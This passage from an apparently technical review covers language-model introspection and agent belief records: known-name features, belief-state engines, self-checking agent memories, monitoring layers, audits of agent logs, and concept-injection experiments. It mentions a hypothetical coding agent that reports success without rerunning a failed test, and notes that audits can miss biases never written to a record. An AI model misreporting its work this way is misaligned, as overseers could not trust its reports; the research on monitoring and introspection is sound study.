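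Haiku's signal depends more on the model's own training than a date does, but it can't show whether the model has the particular fact a user wants. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the circuit reflects a deeper awareness of the model's knowledge or a plausible guess based on who the question is about. A better test would keep the name the same and compare questions that Haiku can and can't answer. If the "known answer" features were active only for the questions it could answer, they would be tracking more than familiarity with the name. Estimates such as P(IK) are at least trained on whether the model answered each question correctly.

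The signal also seems to affect refusals more than explicit statements about knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model a yes-or-no question about whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and adding the known-name feature strengthened that tendency only slightly.

When Haiku declines to answer and writes that it lacks reliable information, the statement meets the grounding and internality criteria because it depends on internal features that are active before the model writes anything. The experiments don't establish metacognitive representation, since a feature that represents only an unfamiliar name could lead to the same refusal.

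## An agent that keeps its beliefs in a separate record

Haiku's signal for familiar names affects how it answers a single question. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop so that it can act and see the results. It may take a hundred steps or more on one task, and it has to keep track of what it has found, what has changed since and what it still needs to find out.

By default, an agent's information about its situation sits in a growing log of actions and results. If a line from step 5 describes a microwave as closed, the line is still there after the agent opens the microwave at step 30. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Memory* that such a log mixes evidence about the past with the agent's own guesses, and that the model has to work out the current situation from it at every step. A separate record describes the current situation directly. It is a knowledge-state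 model kept outside the network as probabilities, written entries or both.

### Memory and belief

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, gave designers an early vocabulary for what an agent stores. Their framework, CoALA, borrows from older AI programs that imitated human cognition. It has four types of memory:

- Working memory holds what the agent needs for its current decision, such as its goal and the latest observation.
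- Episodic memory holds past experiences, such as the steps of an earlier attempt.
- Semantic memory holds facts about the world and about the agent itself.
- Procedural memory holds ways of acting, partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's code.

None of these types requires the agent to store how certain it is. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises existing agent memories for storing conclusions from noisy evidence as settled facts. If a user orders tea twice, an agent might store "prefers tea" and later be unable to tell this guess from something the user had told it. The alternative is to store several possibilities, each with a probability.

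### Updating a belief

Suppose an agent is looking for a bug that is in either file A or file B, and starts by treating the two as equally likely. It runs a test that fails with probability 0.9 if the bug is in A and 0.2 if it is in B. The test fails. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each possibility by the probability of the observation in that case, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

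probability of A after a failure = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

B falls to 0.18. If a second, independent run also fails, A rises to 0.95.

The agent's own actions change the situation too. Suppose that after the first failure, the agent applies a patch that repairs a bug in A 80% of the time. Before the next test, the record should give a probability of about 0.65 that the bug is gone, 0.16 that it is still in A and 0.18 that it is in B. For a full update, the agent therefore predicts the effect of its action and then corrects the prediction using the new observation.

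Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent's actions change a hidden state with certain probabilities, and the agent sees only observations that depend on that state. The belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states given everything the agent has done and seen. According to a classic result, it contains all the information from the log that the agent needs to choose the best action.

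### The Belief-State Engine

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) applied this result to language models. The engine is a small program that runs outside the model. After each action, it takes the observation, performs both steps of the update and writes a new prompt. The prompt describes the task and lists the possible states with their probabilities, but leaves out the log. The model replies with one action, and the software makes a new call to the model for the next step.

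They hide the log from the model because two logs can support the same belief but differ in order or wording, and those differences may change how the model acts. They prove that, with the engine, the model's choice depends on the past only through the belief. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the model chooses well.

The researchers designed a large study but could afford to run only part of it. They compared three agents, all using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One used the engine, another kept a written summary of its beliefs that the model was supposed to revise at every step, and the third saw only the latest observation.

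In the first task, a classic puzzle called Tiger, the agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the other loses 100. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100). After two results that agree, the probability of being right is 0.97 and opening gains 6.7 points on average, so the agent does better to listen again before opening a door.

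The second task simulates an attack on a network of six machines. Each machine is either vulnerable or secure, so the network has 64 possible states. The agent's scans are sometimes wrong. The table gives the results for 40 runs of each task. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. A lower Brier score is better.

| Measure | Latest observation only | Written summary | Belief-State Engine |
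|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: success rate | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Tiger: average return | −12.0 | −12.0 | 3.1 |
| Tiger: average times listened | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Network: average return | −5.4 | 7.9 | −2.8 |
| Network: Brier score | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

On Tiger, the engine's advantage came from listening more before opening a door. The other two agents always opened one on their first turn, relying on a single reading. This suggests that seeing explicit probabilities led the model to gather more evidence. The result doesn't show that written records lose information over time, because the agent with the written summary never had to carry its record from one step to the next. The difference was also only six games out of 40. When the researchers ran the engine again with the same settings on 25 games, it succeeded in 84% of them.

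On the network task, the written summary had the highest average return and the best Brier score, but the differences in return were well within the range of chance. Each agent gathered its own evidence, so an agent with exact updates could still end up with a worse belief if it chose less informative scans. When different logs supported the same belief, the model's choices were more consistent with the engine than with the written summary. But the agent that saw only the latest observation was the most consistent of the three, so consistency isn't a sign of a good belief. These results support an improvement only on Tiger, and only weakly, although the paper's abstract reports improvements on both tasks.

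In another Tiger experiment, the researchers switched off the correction step, so the belief stayed at even odds whatever the agent heard. The model received the same prompt every turn, and in 23 of 25 games it was still listening when time ran out. This shows that the model acts on the record. It also shows a drawback of hiding the log, since nothing in the prompt indicated that the model had already listened many times without learning anything.

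### Coherent and wrong

In both tasks, the engine took its probabilities from the task's specification. A programmer rarely knows how often a test would fail if the bug were in a particular file, so that probability has to be estimated, and the language model is an obvious tool for this. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a way to learn such probabilities from experience, starting from a language model's general knowledge.

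Suppose the model supplies the figure of 0.9 for the test on file A, but the true figure is 0.3. The record still gives A a probability of 0.82 after a failure, while the correct figure is 0.60:

correct probability of A = (0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.60

The record is coherent, because its probabilities add up to 1 and it follows Bayes' rule exactly. It is also wrong, and further evidence can make it worse. After a second failure, the record gives A a probability of 0.95, when the correct figure is 0.69. If the first run had passed instead, the record would have lowered A's probability to 0.11 rather than the correct 0.47, and the agent might have stopped looking there.

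The engine flags an observation only if it should have been impossible given the current belief. A failed test is possible whichever file contains the bug, so the engine wouldn't flag it. Over many runs, someone could notice that the test fails less often than expected, but the engine doesn't make that comparison. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the probabilities supplied to the engine are wrong.

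### A written record with its own checks

The engine also needs a complete list of possible states, which few practical tasks provide. Luo and colleagues let the model write and update the record instead. Their system, PoS ("Progression of States"), records the relevant objects, their conditions and the relations between them. Entries for conditions and relations include a source and a level of confidence. PoS also lists what the agent still has to find out (epistemic gaps) and what it still has to do (achievement gaps) to reach the goal. The agent works on one gap at a time.

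After each action, the agent drafts an update to the record. A component called the Belief Sentinel then checks the draft for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, and for entries that conflict with the evidence. The agent revises the draft before saving it. The Sentinel uses the same language model as the agent, so both may miss the same errors.

Luo and colleagues tested PoS with three models on four benchmarks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and LOCA-Bench consists of office and data tasks that require software tools. In RCA-100 the agent looks for the cause of a failure in a computer system, and in ClinDiag it diagnoses patients by asking for information. PoS scored highest on every benchmark with every model. The table gives the success rates for Qwen3.7-Plus, including versions of PoS that lack either the consistency checks or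 the part that helps a stuck agent recover.

| Method | ALFWorld | LOCA-Bench | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 62.7% | 43.6% | 24.3% | 38.9% |
| Best competing method | 72.4% | 52.6% | 28.2% | 41.9% |
| PoS | 88.8% | 56.4% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| PoS without consistency checks | 73.9% | 44.6% | 31.1% | 44.5% |
| PoS without recovery | 73.1% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 42.4% |

The consistency checks mattered most on LOCA-Bench. Without them, PoS did only 1 point better than the full log with one model and slightly worse with the other two. Writing down beliefs apparently helped little there without the checks.

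The checks require a lot of computing. On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS used about five times as many tokens as the agent with the full log. The researchers gave each method the same limit on actions but not on computing, so a simpler method given five times as many tokens might have closed some of the gap. A good record also can't make up for missing knowledge. In many of the wrong diagnoses on ClinDiag, the agent had received the right information but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it.

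### Agents that get stuck

Luo and colleagues use the term "Belief Trapping" for an agent that keeps acting without making meaningful progress. The belief need not be false, since an agent can correctly record that it doesn't know something and still keep searching in the wrong place. PoS detects trapping with a health score based on the last eight updates:

health = 1 − gap persistence × (the larger of stagnation and recurrence)

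Gap persistence is the share of gaps at the start of this period that stayed open throughout. Stagnation is the share of updates without progress, and recurrence measures how often the relevant part of the record returns to an earlier state. PoS calculates the health score separately for the two kinds of gap and uses the lower result. If every gap stayed open and six of the eight updates brought no progress, the health score would be 1 − 1 × 0.75 = 0.25, which is low enough to count as trapping.

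In one RCA-100 case, Kimi-K3 was investigating slow requests to an inventory service. It kept searching logs that could not determine whether the requests were waiting for a database or the service's own program was slow. PoS detected the lack of progress and directed the agent to stop repeating itself and look for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. After three more actions that achieved little, the agent checked processor activity, which pointed to the program, and submitted the correct diagnosis. Luo and colleagues note that the processor activity alone did not determine the exact fault.

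An agent can pass this test by becoming more confident in a false belief. For diagnosis tasks, PoS adds up the changes in the agent's confidence levels, whether up or down, halves the total, and counts anything above 0.30 as progress. An agent that raised its confidence in a wrong diagnosis from 0.2 to 0.9 would score 0.35, which counts as progress.

*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) defines a trap more strictly and mathematically, as a set of beliefs that the agent never leaves once it has entered, and in which no step is expected to bring it closer to the solution. The paper assumes that a model's updates become less accurate as its uncertainty grows. If so, a confused agent may interpret new evidence so badly that the evidence doesn't help.

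A simpler failure occurs when an assumption keeps the agent from looking in the right place. In one ALFWorld task, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. The egg was already in the can, but the agent searched the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets and drawers until it ran out of steps. It presumably didn't check the can because people seldom keep eggs there.

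### Asking what is still uncertain

The egg example comes from *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). A world model is a program that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. Kumar and colleagues argue that predictions alone are not enough when the agent is uncertain about the present. A driver about to change lanes might imagine several futures in which the change goes well and never think to check the blind spot. Their world model also keeps a belief about the current state, which the agent can query before it acts. If the answer is uncertain, the agent can choose an epistemic action, meaning one that mainly gathers information.

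In ALFWorld, the belief covers the possible locations of each object. If an egg could be in any of five places, each starts with a 20% probability. When the agent opens one and finds no egg, that place drops to zero and the other four rise to 25%. The Sonnet agent queried this belief for places the egg might be and checked the more likely ones first. It then queried the belief again, looked in the garbage can and completed the task.

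Kumar and colleagues tested three models on ALFWorld and two other text-based environments. Combining belief queries with a check that the planned action was possible improved performance in every case, though only slightly where Sonnet was already near the maximum score. Belief queries also helped more than a memory that recorded what the agent had seen and answered "not yet observed" about everything else.

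This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of representing uncertainty, because the researchers wrote the beliefs by hand using the game's own rules for where objects can start. The beliefs therefore included facts that the memory lacked. In the egg task, they ruled out several places that the first agent had wasted time searching. A more informative later experiment made some locations more likely than others and compared an agent that saw the probabilities with one that saw the same locations in random order without them. Both agents eventually completed about the same number of tasks, but the one with the probabilities finished sooner.

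### A monitoring layer

A record only helps if the agent acts on it, which the models in Wang's experiments did not reliably do with their own scores. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) argue that most agent designs lack a layer that monitors progress and intervenes when something goes wrong. They describe the usual design as a model in a loop with planning, memory, tools and control flow (the rules for what happens next). Agents may retry a failed step, but usually nothing oversees the whole run.

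The paper illustrates the need for better oversight with a coding agent that changes "<" to "<=" to fix a test. A later edit accidentally changes it back, and the agent reports success without running the test again. Each step could look reasonable on its own, and a benchmark would record only that the task failed.

Upreti and colleagues recommend moving the agent's knowledge into explicit records, including a list of its own abilities and limits. They predict that agents with such records will monitor themselves better, but leave testing this to future work. PoS provides some evidence that a monitoring layer helps, since removing its recovery component lowered scores on all four benchmarks. But PoS monitors progress on the task and keeps no record of what the model is good or bad at.

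### A proposal to read the record from the activations

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of record, in which software would read an "epistemic state" from the model while it generates text, indicating whether the model was recalling a fact, drawing an inference or guessing. The software would look at how steadily the activations develop, whether attention heads (parallel parts of the attention step) agree and whether repeated samples give the same answer. If these signals suggested instability, it could make the model's output less random, trigger a check or allow more computation. It would also store the model's firm statements and look for unexplained reversals.

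This is a proposal without experiments. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the signals hypotheses and warn that they vary between models and tasks. A change in the activations might also come from a small change in wording, with no change in uncertainty.

Some evidence supports parts of the idea. Probes and disagreement among repeated samples can both predict errors, though measuring disagreement doesn't require access to the activations. The evidence for a general epistemic state is much weaker, because probes often transfer poorly to new kinds of problems. The proposal's claim that models have no internal signal for fragile reasoning and no means of regulating it is also too strong, since Haiku's features for unknown names help it decline to answer.

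### What an audit can find

The Belief-State Engine logs every belief, observation and action, so an auditor can repeat the arithmetic and question a figure such as 0.9. The auditor can also judge whether an action made sense given the belief. If an agent in the Tiger game opens a door that it believes is safe with probability 0.85, the auditor can see from the log that it chose an expected loss of 6.5 points over the 1-point penalty for listening.

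These records don't meet the criteria for introspective awareness, because they describe the task rather than the model's internal state. The confidence levels the model enters in PoS could in principle draw on its internal state, but Luo and colleagues did not test whether they do.

The record also can't reveal errors inside the network that are never written to it. Suppose a model is biased toward treating file A as faulty because it resembles faulty code from its training data. If this bias leads the model to supply 0.9 instead of 0.3, the auditor can see the number but not its cause. If the bias affects only which file the model opens next, the record may contain no trace of it.

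## Detecting a concept injected into the activations

In concept injection, an experimenter adds a vector for a concept to a model's activations to test whether the model can report something that only its own activations contain. An agent's belief record, by contrast, describes its task, and anyone can read it.

### Making and injecting the vector

To make a vector for bread, Lindsey gave a Claude model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words:

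v = h("Tell me about bread") − average of h("Tell me about [another word]")

The subtraction removes what all these prompts have in common, such as a request for information. Lindsey made vectors for 50 randomly selected words this way.

The prompt for the main test introduces a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half the trials. The model is then asked whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, software adds the vector at a chosen strength from just before the question until the end of the reply. Control trials use the same prompt without the added vector.

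Another Claude model graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought and name the right concept. The claim also had to come before the first mention of the concept.

### What the Claude models reported

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reached their success rate of about 20% when Lindsey injected the vectors about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the standard Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It reported random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a high strength.

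Most trials failed. Weak injections usually had no visible effect, and some affected the reply without the model reporting them. With the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and then wrote that the ocean remained calm. Strong injections could make the reply entirely about the injected concept, as when the vector for "vegetables" led the model to write that "fruits and vegetables are good for me."

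The successes are informative because the model claims to detect a thought before it mentions the concept. Until the model writes its first word, the text is identical on injection and control trials. If it begins by claiming to detect a thought on some injection trials and never on control trials, the difference must come from the activations. If it had already mentioned the concept, it could infer the injection from its own words. With some injections in later layers, the model did mention the concept first. In one reply, Opus 4.1 was denying that it had detected anything when it wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer. Lindsey's grading rule excluded such replies.

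The argument applies only to detection, because by the time the model names the concept, the injection has already been making words related to it more likely, as it would in any conversation. The model may also confabulate other details, as Opus 4.1 may have done when it said that one injected thought seemed "overly intense".

The prompt also affected the results. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Lindsey tested nine standard Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1, so success rates may be quite different for models of late 2026.

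### Words the model did not choose

In another experiment, Lindsey tested for introspection indirectly. He gave the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually apologised and called the word an accident.

Lindsey then injected the vector for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the word appeared. The model apologised less often and sometimes accepted the word as its own, in some cases inventing a reason for having thought of it. A vector for an unrelated word had less effect, and injecting the "bread" vector after the reply did not have a similar effect.

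The conversation is the same whether or not Lindsey injects the vector, so an outside reader would have no reason to change their verdict on whether the model meant to write "bread". Lindsey thinks the model compares the word with its earlier activations, which contain a prediction of what it was about to write. On this account, the injection makes "bread" look like something the model had intended to say.

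The injection may also have changed how the model represented the sentence, making "bread" a more natural response. A complete misreading is unlikely, because in a separate test Opus 4.1 could copy a sentence exactly and also name a concept injected over it. A subtler change in the sentence's meaning is harder to rule out. The effect was strongest just past the middle of the network, in an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

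### A bias towards "yes"

An injection could also produce apparent detections by making the model more likely to answer "yes". Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The rate of "yes" answers did not rise.

The result was different for a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) compared the scores the model gave to "YES" and "NO" as its next word. Without an injection, "YES" scored 3.96 points lower than "NO". A strong injection in the first layer raised "YES" relative to "NO" by an average of 3.19 points. The researchers counted any such increase as a detection, which gave an accuracy of 97.3%, even though "NO" still scored higher on average.

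The same injections also raised the score for "YES" by 3.22 points on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on these questions were almost perfectly correlated with the shifts on questions about detecting an injection. A general bias towards "yes" therefore accounted for all of the apparent detection in this model.

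Bias can also depend on a question's wording. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and found little general bias towards "yes", but some on questions that resembled the injection prompt. At one setting, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it made either of these claims. At many other layers, however, it claimed that another model had received an injection about as often as it claimed to have received one itself, so its reports at those layers are poor evidence of introspection.

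In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, used opposite vectors to test whether detection comes from a bias towards answering "yes". They took pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B often detected, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the difference in both directions. If detection depended on a push along a single "yes" direction, at most one of the two injections could trigger it, because reversing a vector that pushes the model towards "yes" would push it away. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs, so a single "yes" direction may contribute to detection in this model but can't fully explain it.

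Another solution is to ask questions that a model can't answer correctly just by being biased towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which sentence it was. Llama chose the correct sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In another test, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths, so that always choosing the first sentence would not help. Accuracy reached 83%, compared with 50% by chance.

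These successes came only from injections in early layers. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the injected sentence. The correct answer then formed gradually over later layers. An injection near the end of the network leaves too few layers for the answer to form.

### Detection without identification

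A model that detects an injection may fail to identify the concept. Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen and Llama with 821 concepts and counted only replies that made sense. At the best layer for each model, Qwen claimed detection 53.9% of the time and Llama 31.7%. Correct identification peaked at 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Neither model claimed detection on control trials, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

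"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses about the injected concept and 21.3% of Llama's. Their other wrong guesses also tended to be common, pleasant and concrete words, whichever concept Lederman and Mahowald had injected. If the detection mechanism carried much information about the injected concept, we would expect more of the wrong guesses to be related to it.

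They separated detection from identification in three further experiments. In the first, they put the concept word into the conversation by replacing the model's earlier "Ok." with "Bread." This raised Qwen's detection rate by at most 11.4 percentage points and its rate of correct identification by up to 17.7. Without an injection, the out-of-place reply never led either model to report an injected thought, so the models were not just reacting to strange text.

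In the second experiment, the injection stopped before Qwen began its reply. Detection stayed about the same, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. The third experiment measured how far into the reply Qwen's guesses appeared. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while correct ones appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35. Apparently the model first detects that something has changed, and the continued injection later helps it find the right word.

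Lindsey had already suggested that detection was the interesting part, since a model under steering tends to talk about the concept anyway. The criterion of metacognitive representation also allows a model to represent only some property of its state, such as being unusual. A model that detects an injected concept without identifying it can therefore still count as introspectively aware, but of much less than "I detect a thought about bread" suggests. When the model says "apple", it may have grounds for reporting a thought but be confabulating what the thought is about.

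### A default denial

Macar and colleagues looked for the detection mechanism in Gemma 3 27B by breaking the model's activations into features, much as the Haiku study did. They found that Gemma denies detecting a thought unless enough internal evidence overrides the denial, which is similar to how Haiku declines to answer unless it recognises a name.

The denial comes from "gate features", which are most active when there is no injection and push the model to answer "No". Hundreds of thousands of other features, called "evidence carriers", respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger. Each is sensitive to changes in particular directions. Some relate to the injected concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to any of several concepts. Together, the evidence carriers suppress the gate features, which makes "Yes" more likely.

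To test this account, Macar and colleagues reset the top gate features to their normal level during injection trials, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gate features' activity from injection trials into trials without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. Turning off the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate feature.

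Resetting the gates had a smaller effect on identification. When the researchers began Gemma's reply with a claim of detection and let it supply the concept, the reset lowered its accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and identification are largely separate.

The default denial seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The raw version of Gemma claimed to detect thoughts on 42.3% of control trials, about as often as on injection trials. Macar and colleagues also followed another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, through its training. It still gave many false alarms after training on example answers, but almost none after direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses many pairs of answers to train a model to prefer one answer in each pair.

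The ability to detect injected concepts appears to come from DPO's comparison between preferred and rejected answers. Macar and colleagues trained their own copies of OLMo and subtracted the detection rate on control trials from the rate on injection trials. The difference was +14.4 points after DPO, but −13.5 points after training only on the preferred answers, which means that the second model reported injected thoughts more often when there were none. DPO worked with every type of training data they tried, so the examples didn't need to be about introspection. They don't know why DPO has this effect.

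Low detection rates may also partly reflect post-training that teaches models to deny thoughts they could report. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

Activations from failed trials also point to suppression. Lederman and Mahowald used the logit lens to see which answer the middle layers favoured when the models answered "no" despite an injection. The ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials, but it fell in the last layers. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar drop. They suggest it may occur because training on human feedback discourages claims of unusual abilities, because such claims are rare in ordinary text, or because the model defaults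 to a cautious "no" on unfamiliar questions. They did not test these explanations, but the difference between the raw and post-trained versions of Gemma favours the first.

### Gate heads and router heads

To find where a concept was injected, the model also has to carry information from one part of the text to another. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, by Zou, Sun and colleagues, describes the attention heads that do this.

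Their prompt contains ten labelled tokens. They inject a concept at one of these tokens or at none, and the model must give the label of the affected token or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores for the model's first output token, so it can't depend on anything the model has already written, and no other model has to grade it. They use six sets of labels, including digits, letters and number words, in normal and shuffled order. The table gives the average accuracy, with the range across the six sets in brackets.

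| Model | Right position on injection trials | "None" on control trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% (44–65%) | 89% (73–97%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% (27–72%) | 63% (13–97%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% (39–84%) | 88% (50–100%) |

All three models did much better than the 10% expected from guessing the position. But the researchers tested each model only on the 300 concepts it had located best in earlier trials, which gave it an advantage. Some control results were also poor. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama reported a position on 87% of the trials without an injection.

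Zou and colleagues used activation patching to find the heads involved. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, 3% to 4% of the total, affects whether the model reports any position, and they call these gate heads. Replacing the gate heads' outputs with outputs from a trial without an injection made the model answer "none" more often, and doing the reverse made it report positions that had received no injection. In a later layer, one or two router heads help select the position. They attend to the token just after the injected one, and redirecting the heads' attention to another candidate tended to change the model's answer to that candidate.

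Combining two trials gives the clearest evidence that the groups have different roles. Zou and colleagues took the gate heads' outputs from a trial with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a trial with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' trial in 38% to 40% of cases and the position from the gate heads' trial in only 3% to 5%. When the gate heads' outputs came from a trial without an injection, the router heads could not fully restore the reports.

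The gate heads also help explain why models notice some concepts more easily than others. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token. Both are lists of d numbers, and the match between them determines how much attention the token receives:

attention score = (query · key) ÷ √d

The main change an injection made to the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for concepts the models located well as for concepts they located badly, but the query responded to it 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. Detection therefore depends partly on the size of the change and partly on whether it lies in a direction the attention heads already respond to.

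The two studies use similar names for different mechanisms. The gate features in Gemma 3 27B hold back a report until something suppresses them, while the gate heads pass on a signal that makes a report more likely. Macar and colleagues also found that disabling whole attention layers had little effect on detection. The tasks may explain this, since answering "yes" doesn't require the model to know which token changed.

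### Injection or suggestion

Both mechanisms could be part of a general system for detecting unusual activity. Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model that can detect only that its state is unusual will therefore appear to detect that its activations were altered.

To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition. Before asking the usual question, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This may put the model in an unusual state, but nobody has changed its activations directly.

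Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result when they could report only an injection or nothing, and they raised few false alarms on ordinary control trials. But they also often classified the gaslight trials as injections. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, that the prompt had manipulated the model. Llama performed close to chance and tended to answer that its activations had been altered, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed when given three options.

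The models' reports therefore seem to follow unusual states in general, not injections in particular. This is a good reason not to describe them as awareness of steering. But as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the models lack introspection. A system could represent its own state accurately without representing what caused it, just as a person can notice feeling anxious without knowing whether coffee or bad news caused it.

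Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly does not rule out introspection. They argue that a report of an anomaly can still meet Lindsey's criteria, including metacognitive representation, because the gate heads can block a report even when the router heads supply the position.

This reply is fair if introspection is defined as Lindsey defines it, but it doesn't meet the stronger requirement of second-order computation, since the gate could still work like a smoke alarm. Zou and colleagues tested the simplest such alarm, one that responds only to the size of a disturbance, by injecting random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors. The models located the random vectors less often than chance, so size alone can't explain the study's results, although a more selective alarm still could.

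When a model correctly reports an injection at the start of its reply, the report meets the criteria of accuracy, grounding and internality, and it requires privileged access. The experiments have not shown that the report involves metacognitive representation or second-order computation.

### A trace that is easy to read

An injection may also leave a trace so obvious that it is easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested this with OLMo 3 32B, whose developers released versions saved at many points during its training. They injected a vector four times as large as the typical activations into one of nine sentences and asked the model which one they had altered. They also trained a linear probe to predict the altered sentence from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the accuracy of the probe and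 of the model's answers. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

| Stage of training | Layer of injection | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, a simple classifier could already read the answer from the activations at the last token, but the model couldn't report it. The released base model could usually report it if the injection was in the first layer. That model had not gone through post-training, so locating an injection doesn't depend on the kind of training that reduced false alarms in OLMo's yes-or-no answers. A forced choice between nine sentences doesn't require the model to decide whether an injection occurred.

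Even before any training, the probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time. In a separate experiment, Rubin and colleagues used three networks with random weights and left out the question. With an even stronger injection, the probe was right 31.5% of the time immediately after the list of sentences and 21.5% after another 256 tokens. The trace spreads because attention carries information from each token to later ones, even when its weights are random. When the researchers blocked attention from later tokens to the altered sentence, the trace disappeared from those tokens.

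These results make successful localisation weaker evidence that a model can inspect its internal states in general. To locate an injection, a model needs a trace of it at the point where it answers and a way to turn that trace into the right label. The architecture provides some of the trace without any training, so success mainly shows that the model has learned to link the trace to the answer. It may have no such link for other internal states, such as the reasons for a decision or a doubt about a fact, and those states may not leave such a clear trace.

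But the result doesn't make localisation trivial. The probe learned its link from 288 labelled examples, while the model had to learn its own during training and received no labelled examples. In the comparison at 8.4 billion tokens, the model's failure doesn't show that it lacked access to the trace, because a model at such an early stage may not understand the question. Rubin and colleagues also don't show that the trained model uses the same information as the probe.

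Their results also complicate the evidence against the simple alarm explanation. With the injection at layer 6, the released model located random vectors 32.6% of the time and concept vectors 42.8% of the time, both well above chance. Zou and colleagues had found no such ability with random vectors, but they used different models and had selected concepts that those models located well. OLMo, at least, can locate a strong disturbance even when it doesn't represent a recognisable concept.

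### Training models to report injections

If the information is already present, a little training might be enough for a model to report it. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that they added to Gemma's activations on every trial, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. The detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points, still with no false alarms, and the share of trials in which the model also identified the right concept rose by 54.7 points.

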